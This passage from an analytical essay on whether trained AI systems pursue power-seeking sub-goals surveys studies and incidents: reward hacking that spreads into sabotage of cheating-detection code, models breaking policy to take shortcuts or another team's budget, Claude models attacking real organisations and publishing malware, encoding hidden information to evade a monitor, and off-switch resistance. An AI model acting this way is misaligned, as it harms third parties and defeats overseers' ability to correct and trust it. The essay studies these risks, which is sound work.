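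The general argument still holds, because people will go on to set harder problems, and any system has some problem at the edge of its ability where more computers would help a great deal. Claude's situation also differed from that of Minsky's machine. It was working with a mathematician who chose the direction, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone had built it to maximise the chance of a proof by any means. We can't tell from a single success whether Claude took over nothing because it lacked the means, had no need to, or had gained other values from its training.

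A machine whose only goal was a certificate saying "proved" could fool the program that checks the proof, which would be easier than conquering the Earth. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during the year, and that some people wondered whether an agent would exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false result. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on Alpöge's proof, working from an inert copy that no malicious code could reach. This is the kind of defence Barak and Edelman hoped for, and it was ready in time. It works because mathematics has an exact standard of success, which a goal like "run this company well" lacks.

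People disagree about how far the achievement carries over to other fields. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He expects the methods to extend to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at building AI. Williams thinks this is possible, but so is a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Barak and Edelman would count a proof as a short-term goal, however long it takes to find, because anyone with the right software can check it. Their argument implies that we should expect AI to succeed at this kind of task, so the proof is strong evidence of planning and persistence where feedback is perfect, but much weaker evidence about plans that involve other people.

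It is also evidence that experts can badly misjudge when a system will gain an ability. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. It raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said the company didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still pointed to 2035. A developer who counts on a system being too weak to interfere is making the same sort of forecast about *r*, usually with less public evidence and far fewer people checking it.

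## What do systems trained on an objective turn out to pursue?

Premise 1 is that the trained system pursues a fixed objective. Programmers wrote that behaviour into Stockfish, but a neural network has it only if training produces it. Training adjusts the network until it scores well, and we need experiments to find out what the trained network pursues.

### What a reward does

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that systems trained to earn reward usually do not end up pursuing reward itself. In the training methods he had in mind, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and carry it away. The robot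 may later learn that the button changes its behaviour. But no press has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button.

Training selects the systems that earn the most reward, and a system that wants reward should earn a lot of it. Turner replied to this objection that training selects just as strongly for systems that want anything that always goes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain square, and that square holds the only red object, training can't separate a robot that wants reward from one that wants to reach the square or one that likes red things. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

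The Bellman equation defines the value of every state in terms of reward. A system that learns by trial and error is guaranteed to learn those values only if it keeps trying all the relevant actions, and real systems, like people, never try most of what they could do. The equation therefore doesn't show that a trained system will pursue reward. Turner notes that if the theorems behind this guarantee applied to people, learning would force them to cross the world for the most rewarding drug.

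Turner's reasoning relies on instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish and understands how training works should avoid pressing its own button, because pressing it would make the robot care about something else. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. So even if Turner is right about reward, Omohundro's argument can still apply to whatever the system cares about instead.

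The essay offers a mechanism but no experiments, and Turner said he had not yet analysed language models that go through reinforcement learning after pretraining on text. Pretraining could make a large difference. Turner thought a system would most easily come to pursue reward if it already made some decisions for the sake of reward. A language model has been trained on text about tests, scores and examiners before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts like "what will the tests check?", which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

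Hubinger and colleagues suggested in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training could also produce a network that runs its own search in pursuit of its own objective, which they called mesa-optimisation. The Sokoban networks that form and revise routes come close to this. But a network can also pursue the wrong goal through learned habits, without searching, and a network that does search could have the right goal but pursue it by means nobody wanted.

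### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The agents played simple video games with levels generated by a program, so they could not succeed by memorising the levels.

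In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

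The researchers also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so either choice was consistent with its training.

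In the last game Langosco and colleagues tested, keys and chests, a sub-goal became a goal in its own right. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was nearly always useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless to it. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. The reward was correct throughout. They suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it received rewards, which made them easier to learn from.

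Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether these agents really had goals. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent was trying to maximise some reward or that it was following a policy that maximises nothing. They calculated how probable each explanation was in a small grid world. An agent that went to the place where its target used to be was goal-directed with probability 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when they changed its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

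Another of their experiments makes it harder to say what the CoinRun agent's goal was. The agent's network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the value of each state. The critic gave high values to states near the wall at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when the coin was absent. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran straight on in all 114 cases. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall. The agent was competent, but it does not fit well with the idea of a system with one fixed objective.

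Later work has found several ways to prevent these failures. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward and went for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the example of keys and chests, where levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish an agent that values only chests from one that also values keys, but levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do. The method concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a few levels that distinguish the two goals can have a large effect.

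All of these methods require situations in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different actions. Such situations are easy to create when the substitute goal is to reach the right-hand end of a screen. They would be much harder to create if the two goals led to different actions only when a system had a real chance to act without supervision, because its designers could not safely give it that chance.

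### Would a language model make the same mistake?

Thorstad thinks many of these examples depend on very simple systems. He accepts that trained systems will often be misaligned to some degree, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. But to argue for catastrophe, one has to show that a system would give far too little weight to people losing power, or would value some other goal so highly that enough of it would outweigh any harm. He expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

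Thorstad also draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and so are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He tested this by talking to GPT-4o about Russell's cancer example, and the model listed sensible strategies and refused to give everyone tumours. When he asked it about keys and chests, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game awarded points for opening chests.

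Russell's example assumes that designers have to reduce what they want to a short formula. A designer can now write "find a cure for cancer" and expect a good language model to interpret the instruction as ruling out killing the patients.

But the agent that collected keys had no instructions to misread. Training strengthened whatever tended to earn reward, and that included picking up keys. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the reward can also strengthen behaviour that the model would describe as wrong. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could identify the game's purpose, but not how it would play after earning thousands of rewards for collecting keys.

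Language models, like people, often break rules they know. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a business simulation, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. The model would have answered a question like Thorstad's correctly, but that answer would not have predicted what it did.

### When models learn to exploit their rewards

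In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They further trained a pretrained language model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it appeared to succeed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

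The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it any reward. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. This weakens any argument that relies on a model's refusal in a chat, as Thorstad's does.

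The study is weaker evidence that the model was pursuing sub-goals. The researchers' main explanation is that the model had learned from text that cheating goes together with other bad conduct, so rewarding it for cheating made it behave more like a bad character in general. They tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It kept cheating, but the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. If the model had been sabotaging code as a calculated step towards more reward, it is hard to see why permission to cheat would have made so much difference.

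The result only partly supports Thorstad. As he would expect, the model understood that cheating was wrong, but that understanding seems to have helped the misbehaviour spread. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where they would work, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary models. The general pattern may still be common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from recent experiments that learning to exploit rewards often affects behaviour well beyond the original task.

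### Hide-and-seek

We can test whether an action is a means to something else by changing how useful it is. The engineer in the coffee example could charge the battery beforehand and see whether the robot still stopped at the charger. Many experiments on trained systems lack such a test, so they show behaviour that would serve a goal without showing that the system chose it for that reason.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is an early example. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues put two teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned it when they could see at least one hider. Neither team earned anything for touching an object. The seekers could not move at the start of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

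Over hundreds of millions of rounds, each team kept finding ways to counter the other's tactics. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them. The seekers then surprised the researchers by using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were holding on to the box beneath them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes too.

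Locking a ramp is a good example of a sub-goal that is valuable because of the reward at the end, and riding a box supports premise 5. But training had enough rounds to strengthen each tactic by trial and error, so the agents may have learned that locking ramps at the start tends to go well without predicting what the seekers would do with them. In the terms used earlier, the sub-goal was at least implicit in the policy, but the experiment doesn't show that anything in the network represented it.

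### What language models say they would do

Language models can describe their plans, which makes it easy to ask them about convergent sub-goals but hard to interpret the answers. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including hacking, self-copying and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour. In one case, a model given the task of making money set out to copy itself. The researchers expected models trained directly by reinforcement learning to show more of these behaviours than models trained on human preferences, and the results pointed that way.

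Comparing finished models can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the models also differ in many other ways. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same 76 tasks to test 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The earliest had learned to imitate example answers, and the next had also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The rest came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers to tasks such as mathematics problems.

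| Version of the model | Responses judged to show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate fell to less than half of where it started, when it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily produced instrumental goals. A larger model from the same family also had a lower rate after reinforcement learning (22.4%) than before it (35.5%), although the researchers didn't test the versions in between. They suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. If so, the result is consistent with the general argument that a system pursues means to its goal, because solving an equation doesn't require power.

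The wording of the tasks may also help explain high scores, but it can't by itself explain why the rate rose and then fell, because every version of the model faced the same 76 tasks. One task asks how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, and tells it to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that answers with a secret plan has roughly followed the instructions. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the tasks by whether they sounded harmful, served a good cause or presented people as obstacles. These differences explained only about 15% of the variation in scores.

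The judging is a bigger problem. When a second model judged the same responses, it agreed with the first in only 55% of cases at the 200-step peak. Two sets of random verdicts, each 46% yes, would agree in about 50%. Agreement rose to 88% for the final version, but random verdicts that were 12% yes would agree in about 79%, because most would be no. The cap on response length might also matter, since a model that learns to reason for longer may run out of space before it reaches the part of its answer that a judge would mark.

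Even a perfect judge could not tell from these answers what the model would do. Language models are trained on many stories in which an AI schemes to survive or gain power, and a question that resembles the start of such a story makes the usual continuation more likely. InstrumentalEval mostly measures whether a model will write this kind of reasoning, so its results resemble means-end reasoning but don't show that the model has a goal.

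### Taking a shortcut when nothing else works

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead tested the actions of ten language models, giving them ordinary office jobs on a simulated computer with policy documents, logs and working tools. Each of the seven jobs had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud computing budget was about to run out. The model could cut the team's usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the model had taken the shortcut.

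The researchers ran every job in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions are more informative than the total. The counts below are calculated from the study's rates.

| Version | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
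|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the job is described as critical | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

This is the best evidence so far that language models choose some unwelcome actions as a means to an end. The change that produced the drop from 17 to 1 is like filling the robot's battery beforehand. The shortcut was permitted in both versions, and the models almost stopped using it when it no longer helped. The rise from 4 to 37 shows that some models will also break a rule when nothing else will complete the task. This fits the Palisade chess experiment, in which the models had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play.

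Role-play and misunderstanding are less convincing explanations here than they were for InstrumentalEval. The researchers reviewed the records and confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting. The model clearly mentioned being in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and in 10 of those it did not take the shortcut. Still, a model can suspect a test without writing it down, or open a policy without understanding that it applies.

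The study supports only a limited form of means-end reasoning, because the jobs were short, the shortcuts were readily available, and the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the user. When the budget procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Both models could predict what the transfer would achieve, so other factors led to their different choices. Premise 6 covers those factors.

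A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that this can easily change. When the official procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs across three jobs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the job was stuck. Telling them that a job was critical had no effect. If they had been weighing the value of success against a fixed reluctance to break rules, higher stakes should have led to more shortcuts.

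Taking credits is a way to finish one job, so the study doesn't show that models seek resources in general. Survival is the best-known convergent sub-goal. Several studies have reported that models interfere with attempts to shut them down, but *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that critics have argued conflicting instructions may explain this.

### Mining without a motive

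The ROME incident, in which an agent used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, may be the clearest case of a trained system gathering resources. The developers' report, *Let It Flow*, says the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs and included attempts to reach other parts of the company's network. The agent started the relevant programs itself.

However, the report doesn't record how often the agent did this, test why it did so, or mention it using the proceeds. Imitation is a plausible alternative explanation. ROME's training data included about a million public code repositories and records of people's work at the command line, and code for mining and for opening remote connections is easy to find publicly. An agent that tries many commands during reinforcement learning might sometimes produce such code without any purpose.

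ROME's mining resembles the pursuit of resources, but the developers didn't vary the circumstances to test whether it was. If ROME had mined more when money or extra computing power would have helped with its task, and stopped when they wouldn't, that would have been good evidence that mining was a sub-goal.

### Harmful steps towards an assigned task

Anthropic has described four incidents in 2026 in which the model's aim is much clearer. In each, a Claude model was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

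In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. It needed an account to do this, and an email address to open the account. To get the address, it tried to get a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it. When that failed, it found a free email service instead. These sub-goals formed a chain much like those of the General Problem Solver. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent over long tasks, but the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models stayed on the task they had been given.

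As far as Anthropic could tell, these models were pursuing only the assigned task. It found no sign that they coordinated with other models or tried to hide what they had done. Their behaviour still fits the general argument, which requires only a single goal and harmful means of pursuing it.

Anthropic at first accepted that Mythos 5 was only playing its part, since the exercise told it to attack something and it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. When researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour did not change much. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw some of the same evidence without the preceding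 events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Mythos 5 stopped when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An internal research model stopped during its own incident once it realised this, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the later stages. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. It became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised one. In all three models, therefore, something could outweigh the task, as premise 6 allows, but this often took more evidence than a careful person would need.

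Such cases are rare in Anthropic's records. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The search doesn't establish a failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet.

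### What the system cards add

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its pre-release tests. In the card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The company later admitted that its testing had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as in the incidents. It had never run a test that combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with no permitted way to succeed.

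OpenAI has since built a test of this kind, based partly on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

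Both companies' newer models did better than the older ones on these tests, so greater ability doesn't necessarily bring more harmful sub-goals. Training evidently affects how far a model will go to finish a task. But even 100 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Astra's developers also designed the test after seeing how earlier models failed, so it may miss kinds of failure they haven't seen.

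A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists this among the limits of its alignment results. Anthropic looked for signs of it inside Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, nevertheless tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains "low".

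Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether it behaves well for the right reasons, but this has become less reliable too. According to OpenAI's card, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of the earlier incidents, those that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

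## What changes if the objective is uncertain, limited or not maximised?

Premise 6 is that nothing else the system values outweighs its useful but unwelcome plans. This is most plausible for a machine that maximises one fixed objective. Designers could instead leave the machine unsure of its objective, give it a goal it can complete, have it settle for less than the best plan, or give it several values at once.

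### The off-switch game

Russell wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses what such a machine would do about its off switch. The paper's robot tries to do what a person would value, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

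Suppose the robot is thinking of reorganising someone's kitchen. It believes that the person would value this at +10 with probability 0.6 and at −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which is true. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person will press the switch in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains a little by waiting, which is worth 9.9, compared with 9.8 for acting.

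The ordinary coffee robot treats a person at the switch as something that would end the delivery, while the uncertain robot treats the person's decision as evidence about whether the delivery was a good idea. This removes the uncertain robot's reason to disable the switch and much of its reason to protect its current goal from correction. It still has other sub-goals, such as keeping its battery charged. Not knowing what the person wants could even give it a reason to collect more money and knowledge, since these help with most things a person might want.

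### When waiting stops paying

If the person in the kitchen chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than the value of acting once *e* exceeds 0.4. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it learns more about its owner. Once it is 95% sure, it will wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and at 99.9%, only for someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions.

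An AI should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a superintelligence might consider all humans as unqualified as the toddler to decide when to switch it off.

They also analysed a more realistic kind of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting is:

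variance × responsiveness − |expected value| × probability of correction

The *variance* measures how unsure the robot is. *Responsiveness* is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as it gets better, averaged over the robot's beliefs. A *correction* is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Someone who presses the switch at random has a responsiveness of zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

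Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently doubtful. In the model, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a machine that resists correction and one that asks too often to be of much use.

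The robot may also have sources of information other than the person. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5, but the robot could err only 5% of the time by reading the person's old messages and deciding for itself. That is worth 5.5, as long as nobody switches the robot off first, so the robot does best to disable the switch before reading them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such an alternative source among the conditions for the result, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational person.

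Even perfect judgement may not be enough if the machine knows things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine someone who wants to delete some files. Their computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only they know which. An assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

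| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So even though the assistant and the person want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly, the best policy is for the assistant to act without asking half the time.

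The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. A superintelligence would probably know a great deal that it could not convey to anyone.

All of this assumes that the programmers built the uncertainty correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a plan that is worth 2 to people in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the machine contains a reversed sign, which would make it value the bad case at +54. A machine with this fault calculates that the plan is worth at least 2 whatever people want, so an order to shut down would not change its choice. The fault and the bad case coincide 5%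 of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5, more than the plan could ever gain.

Forcing the machine to obey the switch helps, but only until it finds a way to avoid the switch. Carey also tried giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from carrying on. A tiny gain from avoiding the switch was then enough to make the machine avoid it. He argues that people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed, so the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being right. Uncertainty about the objective could still be useful as one safeguard among several.

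### A hundred paperclips

Limiting the objective, for example to at least 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible, does not by itself limit what a maximiser does. It will maximise the *probability* that there are at least 100, which never quite reaches 1. If each clip has a 1% chance of being faulty, making exactly 100 meets the target with probability 0.37. Making 105 raises that to 0.9993, and a 106th clip raises it again. The machine can raise it further by checking the clips, checking the instrument it used to check them, and guarding the box. Each gain is tiny, but a maximiser with no other objective will take it, as Bostrom's maker of exactly 32 paperclips did.

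Penalising effort makes the machine stop checking once another round would gain too little. Suppose success is worth 1, and each round of checking subtracts 0.001 and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009, which exceeds the penalty. The next round would gain only 0.0009, so the machine stops. A fixed cap on time, energy or materials has a similar effect. Both weaken the sub-goals of gathering resources and self-improvement, but they also make the machine give up on tasks that turn out harder than expected.

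A penalty on computing has to cover all the computing the machine uses. If the designers count only what runs on the machine's own processor, it can avoid the penalty by sending work to someone else's computer. A machine with a limited objective also still has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished, if doing so adds little to the penalty.

A small target does not guarantee predictable means either. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky quotes OpenAI's account of a security exercise in which o1-preview had to break into a program and retrieve one piece of hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and launched a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

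*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes a system that looks for plans whose expected result falls within a set range, and chooses among them by other criteria, including safety. If the range is 95 to 105 paperclips, more checking doesn't improve on a plan whose expected result is already inside it. A coin toss between 0 and 200 paperclips would also qualify, since its expected result is 100, so the system has to rely on the other criteria to reject such gambles.

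### One step at a time

Shortening a system's horizon is another way to limit it. At a discount factor of 0, the coffee robot would never disable its switch, because that brings no immediate reward. It would also never charge its battery or do anything else that takes more than one step to bring a reward.

In *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried to keep the safety of myopic training without losing all foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer rates how useful that step looks for the rest of the task. Training counts only this rating and any immediate reward, not what happens later. The robot can still learn to charge its battery, because the overseer sees why that helps. It gets no credit for a preparation that the overseer doesn't understand, even if it would have helped later.

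Researchers tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on proper tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

In the second task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. With MONA, changing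 the nationality did not affect its decisions.

It is less clear that the monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality, taught the model to be secretive. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions, the model still hid the information. They suspect it was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third task was a small grid world in which a robot should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The robot can push in two boxes and score twice if it blocks the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

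That agent had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with a learned one, the best version still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. His training runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the low score may be due more to the short training than to the method.

MONA removes a training incentive but may not remove a goal, since a model might already have picked up long-term aims from text. The model can also still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, or by doing something harmful in a single step. The overseer also has to judge plans by how promising they look. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of a model finish each loan decision and used the result as the rating, the hidden encoding of nationality returned.

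The main drawback of MONA is that systems trained with it can miss good ideas that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In 2025 they advised developers not to use it to train the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. They expect it to be more useful for far more capable systems, whose plans people can no longer reliably check.

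### Settling for less than the best

A designer can also keep the objective but limit how hard the system optimises it. This makes sense when the objective is only a rough stand-in for what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a system with five possible outputs. As the system optimised the stand-in harder, the reward people cared about rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar threshold for language models, but also allows for cases in which more optimisation always helps.

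The oldest version of the idea is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. This rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI will choose. Building a maximiser and letting it do the work would also be good enough, and might take the least effort. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that a satisficing AI would remain one if it could build a successor or rewrite itself.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise rule in 2015. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with common actions still more likely than rare ones. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour.

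Suppose that one in 10,000 of the ways people might deliver coffee involves shutting a colleague in a storeroom, that this way is the fastest, and that it causes 1,000 units of harm.

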